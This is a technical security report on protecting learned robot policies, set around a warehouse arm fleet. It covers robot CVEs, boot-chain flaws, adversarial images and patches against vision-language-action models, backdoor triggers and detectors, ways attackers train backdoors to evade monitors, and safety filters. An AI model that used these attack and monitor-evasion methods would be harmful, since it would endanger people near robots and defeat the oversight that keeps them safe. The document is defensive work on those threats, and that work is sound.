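Developers often need remote logins, test pages and hardware debugging connectors while they build a robot, and any of these can be left open by mistake. A hardware debugging connector can be especially dangerous because it may let someone read and change memory, bypassing the operating system. The company should have the supplier permanently disable these connectors, and scan the finished robot for open network ports.

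Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a four-legged robot used by armed forces and security teams, illustrates the danger of an open port. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that, with version 5.5.0 of the robot's controller app, anyone on its internal Wi-Fi could open the administration page without a login, then steer the robot, watch its cameras and change its sensor settings. The Spanish advisory on the flaw says that nobody has reported a fix.

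Each robot also needs its own keys, with permissions that apply only to that robot. Shark vacuum cleaners had separate certificates, but the permissions were too broad. Over 24 hours, the researcher who found the flaw saw responses linked to the command feature from about 674,000 serial numbers in one cloud region. He tested the takeover on only two vacuums, both his own.

### Root access on the Unitree G1

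In August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published *UniBLEed*, which describes how he gained root access to the Unitree G1 EDU humanoid robot. The work took him about three months, according to *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026).

The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) describes two routes to root access. In CVE-2026-76639, an attacker on a neighbouring network could use one faulty service on the robot to reach another that ran commands as root. In CVE-2026-76640, the attack began over Bluetooth, where the robot accepted a first message without pairing but required a key for its Wi-Fi set-up functions. Unitree's cloud service gave that key to anyone with a valid Unitree account, without checking that the account owned the robot. With the key, the attacker could exploit a memory error in the Wi-Fi set-up code to gain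 root access to the computer that controls the robot's movement.

An earlier attack, UniPwn, took over Unitree's Go2, B2, G1 and H1 robots through the Bluetooth interface for setting up Wi-Fi. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* quotes UniPwn's discoverers warning that an infected robot could find and infect others within Bluetooth range. Laflamme demonstrated his own attack spreading, but only between two G1s in one room.

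If the warehouse robots had such a flaw, the effect would depend on which checks each robot has:

| Protection | What an attacker with root access can do | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Hash check in the robot software | Switch it off or change the expected hash | Nothing, if the software is on a writable disk |
| Verified storage with secure boot | Alter the policy in memory or load another one | Making an altered system image pass at the next start |
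| TPM | Get it to sign reports and use keys it has released | Copying its private key or erasing earlier measurements |
| Separate accounts | Act as any account on that robot | The release approvers' keys, which are stored elsewhere |

Verified storage would therefore shorten how long the damage lasts. A restart would restore the approved policy, unless the attacker had changed a start-up setting on a writable part of the disk. The restart would also restore the flawed Bluetooth software, so another infected robot nearby could attack again.

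Unitree added the missing ownership check to its cloud service in July 2026, before Laflamme published. He says this breaks the exact chain he demonstrated, but someone who already had a robot's key could still use it. The memory error required a firmware update. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that, according to Laflamme, Unitree released firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. This version reportedly blocks the attack, but he has not checked it. Whether the two flaws affect other Unitree models is unconfirmed.

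Some descriptions make the attack sound easier than it was. Paganini wrote that it gave access to any G1 within Bluetooth range. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack*, which rates the Bluetooth flaw 7.7 out of 10, says that attackers needed no credentials. They needed none for the robot itself, but Laflamme's chain used a Unitree account to get the robot's key. Since July, that account has had to be linked to the target robot. This cloud fix protects the robot only while its key stays secret, so owners should still install the latest firmware.

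### Flaws in the root of trust

Each check relies on the one before it, so a flaw in the first can undermine all the others. In December 2026 Anthropic reported that its AI models had found such a flaw in Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that manufacturers can build into their chips. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers bugs in which software breaks one of its own implicit rules, often without crashing. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), the flaw was in Caliptra's update process and could let Caliptra run unverified firmware. The developers had patched it by the time Anthropic published.

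Help Net Security gives no CVE number, and two Caliptra vulnerabilities from 2026 could fit. The likelier match, described in NVD's *CVE-2026-11835 Detail* (2026), could let an attacker change firmware after Caliptra had verified it but before Caliptra loaded it. Attestation would still report the hash of the original, so a company that checked remotely would receive a validly signed report about firmware that was not running. The attacker must already control the firmware of another controller on the chip, which helps explain the modest severity rating of 5.6 out of 10.

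The other candidate, described in OSV's *CVE-2026-5818* (2026), let an update bypass Caliptra's check of that other controller's firmware. It is rated higher, at 7.2, but fits less well because the unverified firmware would run outside Caliptra.

Lutra Security's *Caliptra Update-Reset Secure-Boot Bypass via Attacker-Chosen AXI Staging Address (TOCTOU)* (2026) lists versions 2.1.0 and 2.1.1 of Caliptra's ROM as affected by the first flaw and 2.1.2 as unaffected. Since manufacturers write ROM when they make a chip, existing chips with an affected version probably can't receive the corrected one. CHIPS Alliance's specification, *Caliptra*, describes a root of trust for data-centre chips, so the flaw is more likely to matter for the servers on which the warehouse company trains its policy than for the arms.

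Flaws in boot ROMs have affected robot computers too. In 2018 researchers published one in NVIDIA's Tegra X1, the chip in the older Jetson TX1 module. The flaw let someone with access to the USB port run unverified code before secure boot could stop it. Apple's A12 and A13 phone chips have a comparable flaw, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* reports that it is permanent in affected devices.

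Firmware that runs after the boot ROM is easier to fix, but the fix can take months to arrive. Alex Matrosov of Anthropic and Dan Holmes of Google found a flaw in EDK II, open-source code that most server makers use in their start-up firmware. Infobae's *Investigadores de Google y Anthropic detectaron falla de seguridad* (2026) explains that when a computer started up over a network, it copied incoming error messages without properly limiting their length. An attacker who sent a message at the right moment could run code before secure boot took effect. The flaw, CVE-2026-97631, has a severity rating of 9.5 out of 10.

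A fix exists, but each firmware vendor has to add it to its own product and distribute the update. TechRadar's *Most data centers and servers on the planet could be vulnerable* reports that one vendor published the details and a fix before the planned disclosure in January 2027, which gave attackers a head start. Newer Jetson modules also use firmware based on EDK II, but it isn't established that this flaw affects them. The warehouse robots start from their own disks, so the company can switch off network start-up and avoid the problem while it waits for the supplier's answer.

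Robots built around ordinary PC boards may also be vulnerable during start-up. Some boards from ASRock, ASUS, GIGABYTE and MSI reported that they were protecting memory from plug-in devices at this stage when they were not, according to The Hacker News' *New UEFI Flaw Enables Early-Boot DMA Attacks* (2025). An attacker who opened the robot and inserted a malicious card could change the contents of memory before the operating system started. The manufacturers have released updates.

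The company should record each robot's chip, boot ROM version and firmware version in the same inventory as its policy version, so that it can quickly find the robots a new flaw affects. If the flaw is permanent but requires physical access to exploit, an arm in a locked warehouse can probably stay in service until its planned replacement, while a robot in a hospital corridor may have to be replaced sooner.

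## Protecting observations and commands in transit

A robot can run exactly the policy the company approved and still move dangerously if someone alters the observations the policy receives or replaces the actions it sends to the motors. On the warehouse arm, observations and actions travel as messages between programs.

### One observation in, one action out

The driver program for the camera above the shelf publishes a picture as a message, and another program publishes the joint positions. The policy's software rescales both with the scaling file, which an attacker could edit, and sends the policy's chunk of actions to the motor controller in another message.

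If the policy runs on a remote server, the picture also has to cross the warehouse network, and the actions come back the same way. The LeRobot flaw was on this kind of link. Even with that flaw fixed, someone on the network could interfere with unprotected messages in four ways:

| Interference | Effect on an observation | Effect on an action |
|---|---|---|
| Forging | The policy receives a picture of an empty aisle | The arm makes a movement the policy never chose |
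| Replaying | The picture dates from before a worker reached in | The arm repeats a movement that was safe a minute ago |
| Delaying | The policy responds to where the worker was | A correct movement comes too late |
| Dropping | The policy has only old pictures | The arm stops, or finishes its current chunk without correction |

Dropping messages can cause harm because a robot may keep carrying out the last chunk of actions it received. A chunk of 32 actions at 20 a second lasts 1.6 seconds, and an arm moving at 0.5 m/s can travel 80 cm in that time.

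### Finding the most harmful small change

An operator watching the camera feed might spot a forged picture of an empty aisle. A subtler attacker alters the real picture slightly and searches for the alteration that changes the robot's movement most. If o is the observation, δ the change to it and π the policy, the problem is

maximise ‖π(o + δ) − π(o)‖, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single number in the observation, and ε is the limit on it. To get a chosen action a* instead, the attacker minimises ‖π(o + δ) − a*‖ under the same limit. An attacker who has the weights can calculate whether to raise or lower each number, change the numbers slightly and repeat. Training uses the same calculation to adjust weights.

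Tiny changes to an image can have a large effect because there are so many of them. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 colour values. Suppose each value affects the arm's speed equally strongly, some raising it and some lowering it. Random changes then mostly cancel out. If the attacker chooses every change to push the speed in the same direction, the total effect is nearly 390 (√150,000) times the typical effect of random changes of the same size. Real networks are more complicated, but this helps explain why random noise is a poor test of a policy.

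### Attacks that need access to the data stream

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, attacked a walking policy for the four-legged robot ANYmal that had already proved itself in DARPA's underground robotics competition. They trained a second network to falsify the robot's estimate of its orientation, by up to 3°, and the speed command, within 0.5 m/s along each axis, 50 times a second. Neither could change by more than a tenth of its maximum per step. The robot lost its balance on flat ground, in simulation and in reality. It stayed up when the orientation error was at most 2°.

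The robot's ordinary orientation errors reached almost 3° on a flat indoor floor, so the attack's success depended more on how its disturbances were timed and combined than on their size. In simulation, Shi and colleagues also allowed the attack to apply forces of up to 15 N to the feet. Within these limits, false orientation readings, false commands, or foot forces never toppled the robot on their own, but any two of them together did.

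Ordinary testing is bad at finding such weaknesses. On a simpler walking policy, four standard push tests caused no falls in 1,000 trials, while a learned attack with the same maximum force succeeded every time. One hundred volunteers with a background in robotics also had five minutes each to topple this simulated robot by joystick, and three succeeded.

Against VLAs, an attacker can alter the camera image so that the robot stops. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FreezeVLA*, assumed an attacker who has the model's weights and can change its images, but doesn't know what instruction the user will give. Many VLAs can output a code that means "finished" or "do nothing", and the attack makes this code more likely. One part of the program swaps words for synonyms to find instructions that resist freezing. Another part alters the image until those instructions freeze the robot too:

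minimise over δ the maximum over wordings p of loss(π(o + δ, p), freeze), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The loss is low when the model is likely to output the freezing code. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and in the main tests each could change by at most 4.

| Model, in simulation | Frozen by random noise | Frozen by FreezeVLA |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 8.3% | 95.4% |
| SpatialVLA | 0% | 73.3% |
| π0 | 0% | 59.8% |

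On SpatialVLA, lowering the limit on image changes from 4 to 1 made the attack almost useless, while raising it to 8 or 16 brought the average success rate above 95%. Freezing the arm also keeps its camera still, so the same altered image can keep working, whereas a wrong movement would change the view and might end the attack.

The benchmark by Li and colleagues contains the same FreezeVLA rates down to the decimal, although it labels the third model π0-fast. The two teams share members, and the benchmark probably reuses the original results, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

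Stopping is often the safest action for a robot arm, but it is less safe when the arm is holding a heavy box over someone. An operator may also mistake a stopped robot for one that has finished its task.

### Attacks that need only an object in view

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that disrupts a policy when the pattern appears in a camera image. The attacker can change the image only within the patch, but can change that area in any way. The patch has to work from different angles and in different light, so the attacker optimises it over many such variations.

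*One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is one of the strongest recent examples. They designed a 25 cm square patch using the weights of one policy, FastWAM, then tested it unchanged on four other policies by placing it under objects. The table gives average task success in simulation, with 400 trials per figure.

| Policy | No patch | Random pattern | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
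| π0 | 93% | 76% | 24% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86% | 41% |
| LaWAM | 99% | 92% | 42% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96% | 87.5% | 49% |

A random pattern of the same size also lowers the success rate somewhat, so part of the drop comes from unfamiliar clutter. The drop also depends heavily on where the patch is placed. When Liu and colleagues put the optimised patch elsewhere on the table instead of under an object, π0 still succeeded in 50% to 77% of trials.

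The attacker can also choose which object the robot mishandles by placing the patch under it, but still doesn't control what the arm does instead. In tasks with two objects, the team moved the patch under the second one, and the five policies (now including FastWAM) completed only 10 of 300 tasks. In 253 of the 290 failures, the robot had already handled the first object correctly. In the warehouse, someone could put the patch under the glass bottles so that the robot mishandles them but handles the rest of the shelf normally.

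Other patches from 2026 relax different limits on the attacker. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes natural-looking patches that steer a VLA towards a chosen action. For one version, the attacker needs the model's weights. For another, the attacker only needs to submit observations and instructions and record the resulting actions. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a fixed patch made from only the opening part of a task. *VLA-Hijack* (2026) exploits a VLA's need to locate its own arm in the picture. Its patch suppresses the signs of the real arm and imitates an arm somewhere else, and the attack carries over to models with different designs.

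The warehouse company fine-tuned a public model, so an attacker could prepare a patch at home and bring it in on a cardboard box. How well this would work on a real arm is less certain. Li and colleagues placed a printed patch in front of a real arm running π0-fast and reported 42.5% attack success. But that figure counts every failed task, and one of their backdoored versions of the same model failed 40% of its ordinary tasks on the arm with no trigger present. The patch may therefore have caused only a few of the failures, although in one trial the arm crashed into a bin.

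### What ROS 2 can protect

Programs that use ROS 2 exchange messages on named channels called topics. The underlying DDS software lets programs find each other automatically. Without further protection, any device that reaches the network can join and publish on a topic, including one that carries motor commands.

The DDS Security standard, which ROS 2 supports through a set of tools called SROS2, adds three main protections:

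- *Identities.* Each program has a private key and a certificate signed by the company, and proves who it is before the others accept it.
- *Signed permissions.* A signed file lists the topics on which a program may publish or listen. The camera program can publish pictures but not motor commands.
- *Message protection.* Programs that have recognised each other agree on shared keys. They use these to encrypt messages and to add a code that exposes any alteration.

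A robot maker has to switch these protections on. ROS 2 also has a permissive mode, which lets a program without valid credentials start unprotected. The maker should use the strict mode and confirm that a laptop that is on the robot's network but has no credentials cannot read a picture or move the arm.

Nobody appears to have measured what share of working robots have these protections switched on. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) cites a count by the security firm Alias Robotics of more than 643 DDS services, in 34 countries, that can be reached from the public internet. Some may require credentials, but there is rarely a good reason for them to be on the internet at all. About a third of the papers reviewed by Surve and colleagues deal with ROS and DDS security, so a lack of research isn't the cause. A likelier cause is that the protections are hard to use. *SROS2*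 (2022), which presents the tools, describes keeping track of all the parts of a secured system as demanding and lengthy.

Developers also worry about delay. *Security and Performance Considerations in ROS 2* (Kim, 2018) measured how security settings affect performance on wired and wireless networks, and warned that badly chosen settings can slow a robot considerably. Computers and software have changed since then, so the company should measure the delay on its own robots. An uncompressed picture of 640 by 480 pixels is about 0.9 MB. At an illustrative 1 GB/s, encrypting and decrypting it takes about 2 milliseconds, compared with 209 milliseconds for one pass through π0. A motor loop that runs 1,000 times a second has only 1 millisecond per cycle, but its messages are tiny. The company can also authenticate messages without encrypting them, which prevents forgery but lets others on the network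 see the pictures.

The protections have known weaknesses. According to *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, Deng and colleagues found three design flaws in SROS2 in 2022 that let someone keep access they should no longer have. The survey also describes how a tampered copy of the SROS2 tools could steal keys while creating them. The company should therefore create its keys on an isolated machine with verified software. DiLuoffo, Michalson and Sunar point out in *Credential Masquerading and OpenSSL Spy* (2019) that DDS Security assumes a secure operating system and doesn't keep checking the files it relies on. They exploited this with a spying program and an altered settings file. An attacker with root access to a robot can therefore probably send messages that appear to come from the robot's own programs.

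### Missing authentication in two robots

Unitree's four-legged Go2 robot did not check who was sending DDS messages on a channel used to program it. NVD's *CVE-2026-27509* says that an attacker on the same local network could send a program, which the robot saved and linked to a button on its handheld controller. The link survived restarts, and pressing the button ran the program with full administrator rights. MITRE's *Unitree Go2 Missing DDS Authentication Enables Adjacent RCE* (2026) includes CISA's assessment that a demonstration of the attack exists and that the attack gives total control.

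The flaw affects firmware versions 1.1.7 to 1.1.9, and version 1.1.11 of the EDU model. In *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, Laflamme (2026) reports that Unitree released patches in version 1.1.13, but his timeline links that version only to a related flaw. He expects the EDU model to stay vulnerable because of its users' requirements. Owners of that model should keep it on a separate network. Requiring identities and signed permissions would have blocked the attack, because an unknown device could not have used the channel.

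Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 had a similar weakness in the link between the robot and its operator's tablet. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) reports that version 0.27.2 neither encrypted nor authenticated this traffic, so an attacker could record genuine messages, imitate the tablet and take full control of the robot. The robot's internal router also gave a network address to any device plugged into it, and ROS 2 ran without authentication by default.

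Nine months later, a second advisory, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), covered version 5.5.0 of the controller app. It reports that someone on the local network could alter messages in transit, disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control. Neither advisory lists a fix. An attack like this could keep an operator from stopping a robot over the network, so the warehouse arms need a stop button with its own wiring.

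### Genuine messages that are old

An attacker who can't forge a message may still be able to replay a recorded one, because its authentication code remains valid. To prevent this, the sender puts a counter and the time into each message before computing the code. After the policy accepts picture 5,000, it rejects any picture numbered 5,000 or lower. The programs also need new keys after a restart, because the counter returns to zero and they could otherwise accept old messages.

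The timestamp reveals delays that the counter misses, because a late picture may still be the newest one to arrive. This works only if the two computers' clocks agree and the attacker can't change them. If the policy rejects pictures more than 100 milliseconds old, an attacker can still delay every picture by 99 milliseconds, during which a hand moving at 2 m/s travels about 20 cm. A shorter limit reduces this distance but stops the arm more often on a busy wireless network.

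Surve and colleagues list such freshness tests among the existing countermeasures to sensor attacks. The evidence for them comes mostly from reasoning about how they work. That reasoning is strong for replay attacks, but it does not apply if the attacker controls the sending program.

### Genuine pictures of a misleading scene

Cryptography can show that an image came from the company's camera and that nobody altered it in transit, but it can't detect tampering with the scene itself. An image of a shelf with an adversarial patch on it will still pass these checks, because the camera signs whatever it captures.

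A robot can compare its sensors to catch some of these attacks. Wang, Li and Xu (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, noticed that patches that work across many tasks tend to disturb a VLA's internal picture of its own arm. Their defence uses the joint readings, the arm's shape and the camera's calibration to calculate where the arm should appear. It then examines the VLA's visual features to find where the model locates the arm, and measures the disagreement:

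D = √(Σ wₖ dₖ²)

The program divides the image into squares and calculates D = √(Σ wₖdₖ²), where wₖ is the share of arm-like features in square k and dₖ is the distance from that square to the nearest one where the arm should be. If all the arm-like features are in the right place, D is 0. If a patch draws 20% of them to a spot ten squares away, D is √(0.2 × 100), or about 4.5. If D exceeds a set threshold, the program raises an alarm and masks the squares that contribute most to it.

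The method needs no retraining. The team tested it on OpenVLA and π0, in simulation and on a real arm, and reports accurate detection and much better task success under attack. They also tried two attacks designed to evade the check, and both disrupted the robot's task less than the original attacks did.

The check assumes that the joint readings are correct, so an attacker who can falsify both the readings and the image may get past it. It may also miss a patch that disrupts how the policy handles an object but not how it perceives the arm. The tests did not include the patch from *One Patch, Many Policies*, which is placed under an object.

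Surve and colleagues note that researchers usually test sensor defences against one type of attack at a time. The walking robot shows why that is a problem. Its orientation estimate is sometimes almost 3° off even without an attack, so an alarm set to catch the attack would also go off in normal use.

### Training against the attack

Engineers can instead train the policy to withstand bad observations. Shi and colleagues trained a new attacker that could send false orientation readings and commands and apply forces to the feet, then continued training the walking policy in simulation with a 5% chance of facing it. New attackers trained against the improved policy failed to topple the robot, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. The real robot also stayed up while an operator pushed it during the attack. The policy followed speed commands about as accurately as before, with average errors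 changing by less than 0.01 m/s.

Training with random disturbances is a weaker substitute. A robot whose policy was trained with random pushes withstood larger forces than one whose policy was trained without them, but a learned attack still made it fall.

A policy may also learn to resist only the attack it was trained against. In a simpler experiment, the team trained a walking policy against pushes from one side. A new attacker that could push from either side toppled it again, mostly by pushing from the side not used in training.

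VLAs are harder to protect in this way because a camera image gives the attacker about 150,000 numbers to alter, and a patch can go almost anywhere. Neither FreezeVLA nor *One Patch, Many Policies* tests its attack on a policy trained to resist it. If the warehouse company tries this kind of training, it should hold out some patches and patch positions for testing, and train a new attacker against each version of the policy before release.

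## Monitoring a running policy and limiting its actions

A trigger or patch that nobody thought of during training and testing can still reach a working arm. The warehouse company can then rely on a runtime monitor, which raises an alarm when the policy's behavior looks abnormal. It can also rely on limits on speed, force and distance, which restrict the arm whether or not anyone notices a problem. The company needs both, because a monitor can miss an attack or react too late, and the arm can still cause harm while staying within its limits.

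### What a monitor can watch

| What it watches | Typical warning sign | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | An unknown program sends motor commands | A backdoor, because every message is genuine |
| Inputs | A picture or instruction unlike normal work | A trigger made of everyday objects |
| Internal activations | Values unlike those in clean runs | A backdoor trained to imitate clean activations |
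| Actions | Successive chunks of actions disagree | A smooth movement towards the wrong object |
| Outcomes | More drops or close passes than last week | The first harmful movement |

Most recent detectors for VLAs monitor activations or actions, and most are designed to detect ordinary failures rather than attacks. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on activations from successful and failed runs to output a failure score at each step. Computing the score adds less than a millisecond. On simulated tasks not included in the detector's training data, the better of two versions scored a failed run higher than a successful one about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

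An alternative is to sample several possible actions at each step and check whether they agree. This needs no access to activations, but drawing ten samples instead of one made two VLAs 1.5 and 2.2 times slower.

### Setting the threshold

The monitor raises an alarm when its score crosses a threshold. The company can set the threshold with *conformal prediction*, a method that uses only clean runs. Suppose it records the highest score from each of 999 clean picks and sets the threshold at the 990th smallest of those scores. The highest score from a new clean pick is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, and only 10 of those places are above the threshold, so the false-alarm rate is 1%.

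SAFE changes the threshold during the run because scores naturally rise and fall as a task progresses. *FailureSpot* (2026) does the same.

The 1% figure holds only if new picks resemble the recorded ones, and it doesn't measure how many failures the monitor catches. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a threshold that must meet two targets, a maximum rate of false alarms and a minimum rate of early detection. An alarm counts as early if it comes by the time the policy makes an obvious mistake or gets stuck. Both targets held in every run that the method certified, compared with 57% to 71% of runs for other detectors. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm target held in only 40% to 86% of certified runs, compared with at most 21% for the other detectors. The company should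 therefore reset its thresholds whenever it adds a new kind of product or changes the lighting.

Detecting failures early is difficult partly because detectors tend to learn what a run looks like after it has failed. Podolinsky and colleagues trained their detector on the period before the failure, which improved early detection by up to 30% over the strongest learned alternative. In SAFE's examples of failures on a real robot, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped out of the gripper, when it can only prevent further mistakes.

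### Detectors against backdoors

*TrustVLA* (2026) looks for backdoors directly. In a normal scene, the network is more certain about some parts of the image than others, but its uncertainty became nearly uniform when a BadVLA or INFUSE trigger was in view. TrustVLA raises an alarm when it finds this pattern along with other unusual activations, then covers small areas of the image to find the one responsible. In simulation, it caught 99.5% of runs triggered by BadVLA and all of those triggered by INFUSE, with no false alarms in 2,000 clean runs for each attack.

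A detector that recognises two attacks may not recognise a third. When *TMT* compared eleven detectors, TrustVLA again caught every BadVLA run but did badly against GoBA, which sends the arm smoothly to the wrong object. The table shows simulation results for GoBA, first on tasks the detectors had not seen and then when they could be fitted on clean runs from every task.

| Detector | Caught, new tasks | False alarms, new tasks | Caught, familiar tasks | False alarms, familiar tasks |
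|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 0.6% | 37.4% | 85.8% | 3.4% |
| LogpZO | 0.3% | 41.4% | 99.6% | 11.6% |
| ReDiffuser | 15.1% | 0.3% | 69.0% | 4.4% |
| FIPER | 5.1% | 1.1% | 69.6% | 3.8% |
| TrustVLA | 18.0% | 50.9% | 18.6% | 22.2% |
| TMT | 83.4% | 8.6% | 95.4% | 0.6% |

The first four are general anomaly and failure detectors, and the comparison used only one component of FIPER and one of ReDiffuser. *TMT* also presents the detector that performed best. Even so, familiarity clearly matters a lot. A warehouse arm does much the same job all day, so the company can fit a detector on nearly everything the arm does, but a household robot's owner can't do the same.

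Results also vary between robots. RND, which learned what normal joint readings look like, caught every GoBA attack on a real arm without a false alarm, even on new tasks. The company has to test a detector on its own arms before relying on it.

Detection can also come too late. On new tasks, TMT needed an average of 5.7 policy queries to detect DropVLA, the attack that opens the gripper. If each query produces 1.6 seconds of movement, detection takes about nine seconds, and the arm will have dropped the bottle long before then.

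### Attackers who know the monitor

An attacker who knows how a monitor works can train the backdoor to evade it. *Learning to Verify* (2026), which concerns image classifiers, warns that a detector may stop fixed attacks but fail once the attacker includes the detector's score in the attack's objective. The slow-losing player that Guo and colleagues trained similarly evaded their search for triggers.

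*TMT* did not test an informed attacker, and TrustVLA did so only on a small scale. The attacker retrained BadVLA with a penalty for any difference between triggered and clean runs in the features that TrustVLA measures. At both penalty strengths tested, TrustVLA caught all 50 triggered runs and raised no false alarms in 50 clean ones. This is encouraging, but 50 out of 50 is compatible with a true detection rate of about 94%, and the test covered one attack on one group of simulated tasks. A more determined attacker would try many more variations, and TrustVLA's statement of limitations excludes attackers who adapt to it.

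The company should therefore keep its choice of monitor and its thresholds confidential, while assuming that an insider knows them.

### The alarm arithmetic

Suppose the fleet makes 100,000 picks a day and 10 of them contain a trigger. A monitor that detects 90% of triggers and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other picks would catch 9 of the 10 and raise about 1,000 false alarms. At two minutes each, reviewing the roughly 1,009 alarms would take about 34 hours of staff time every day.

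In general, the share of alarms that are real is

share real = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

where p is the share of picks with a trigger, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate. When p is tiny, F matters far more than D. Perfect detection would add one real alarm a day, while a lower false-alarm rate would remove hundreds of useless ones:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Share real |
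|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9 | 47% |

Published tests are too small to show that a monitor achieves the false alarm rate in the last row. TrustVLA's 2,000 clean runs without a false alarm are compatible with a rate of 0.15%, or 150 false alarms a day. Demonstrating a rate of 0.01% would take about 30,000 clean runs with no false alarms. The fleet makes that many picks in a few hours, but the company can't be sure they are all clean. If the recordings used to set a threshold that allows very few false alarms include triggered picks, the high scores of those picks can raise the threshold above the attack's scores.

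A good failure detector should also raise alarms for ordinary failures. If the policy ordinarily fails 5% of 100,000 picks a day, that is about 5,000 alarms a day. These may help the arm recover, but they would hide the handful caused by an attack.

### Making alarms usable

The robot can respond to an alarm without waiting for a person to review it. The arm can slow down, move back and retry the pick by a simpler method. If this adds 30 seconds, 1,009 alarms a day take up about 8.4 hours of arm time. The 200 arms work a total of 1,600 hours a day, so the loss is about 0.5%, which makes a monitor with 1% false alarms quite usable.

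The software can also try to remove the trigger from the image. TrustVLA fills in the suspicious area, and stops the policy safely if it finds no area that brings the score back to normal when covered. On a real arm, a trigger cut success on two tasks to 1 in 30 each. TrustVLA raised it to 15 and 24 in 30, compared with 17 and 28 when no trigger was present. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, similarly cleaned suspicious areas outside the part of the scene needed for the task. Their robot completed all five triggered trials, and on a small onboard computer it finished 29 task cycles in ten minutes instead of 32. This defence would miss a trigger on the object the arm has to pick up.

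*Two monitors.* The company can require two monitors to agree before it calls a person. If each detects 90% of triggered picks and raises false alarms on 1% of clean ones, and their errors are independent, both will go off on about 10 clean picks and 8 triggered ones a day. The full version of FIPER also requires two signals to agree. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) raises an alarm if either of its two signals crosses its threshold, which catches more failures but nearly doubles the false alarms when errors are independent. An odd reflection may well set off both monitors at once, so the gain from requiring agreement will be smaller in practice.

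Staff can group alarms by what they have in common. If a blue mug is the trigger, about 9 in 10 picks with the mug in view will raise an alarm, compared with 1 in 100 other picks. A daily list of objects and phrases ranked by alarm rate would put the mug near the top, if the software can recognise and record it. The detector of Podolinsky and colleagues also predicts the type of failure, such as a bad grasp, so staff can also group alarms by failure type. Triggers with several parts are harder to find by grouping.

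An attacker may try to make the monitor less sensitive by causing harmless alarms until staff raise the threshold. Changing a threshold should therefore require the same approval and signature as changing an action limit. Incident response covers what staff do once they believe an alarm is real.

### Speed limits, force limits and a simpler controller

The simplest protection is a maximum speed that the motor controller enforces regardless of the policy's output. Halving the speed cuts the energy of an impact to a quarter. A moving mass of 10 kg has 5 joules of kinetic energy at 1.0 m/s and 1.25 joules at 0.5 m/s. With braking at 5 m/s², its stopping distance also falls from 10 cm to 2.5 cm. A force limit stops the arm when it pushes too hard, but only after contact. Surve and colleagues call for such hard limits at the control level, combined with automated recovery.

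The company can also keep a conventional controller ready to take over. It might be programmed only to stop the arm, withdraw it along a tested path and put down what it is holding. Engineers can inspect and test such a program far more thoroughly than a network with 3 billion weights.

The takeover has to begin while the simple controller can still prevent harm. If an arm moving at 1.0 m/s needs 0.1 seconds to switch controllers and then 10 cm to brake, it travels 20 cm before stopping, so the switch has to begin at least 20 cm before the area the arm must not enter. If the arm is holding something heavy over a person, the controller should move the load aside before it stops.

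The simple controller must not depend on the camera or software that the attacker may have altered. It also lets anyone who can cause alarms halt work by repeatedly switching the policy off, though halted work is usually much better than a collision.

### How a safety filter works

A safety filter makes smaller corrections. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not an Accident*, describe filters that replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one. Many filters use a *control barrier function*, a number h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of safety. The filter solves

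minimise ‖u − u_policy‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −λh

Here u is the action sent to the motors, u_policy is the action the policy requested, dh/dt is how fast h changes, and λ sets how quickly the robot may approach the edge. The closer the robot is to the edge, the more slowly h is allowed to fall.

For the warehouse arm, let h be the distance d to the nearest person minus 0.5 m. If the person stands still and the arm approaches at speed v, then h falls at rate v. With λ = 1 per second, the condition becomes

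v ≤ (d − 0.5 m) per second

| Distance to person | Highest approach speed | Result if the policy requests 1.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 m | 1.3 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.8 m | 0.3 m/s | 0.3 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | Stop |

An arm that starts 0.8 m away and always moves at the highest permitted speed will be 0.61 m away after one second and 0.54 m away after two. The distance keeps approaching 0.5 m but never reaches it. If the person walks towards the arm at 0.5 m/s when they are 0.8 m apart, the same condition requires the arm to back away at 0.2 m/s.

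The filter applies the same correction whether the policy commanded 1.0 m/s because of a backdoor, an altered reward or an ordinary mistake. This is its main advantage over monitoring.

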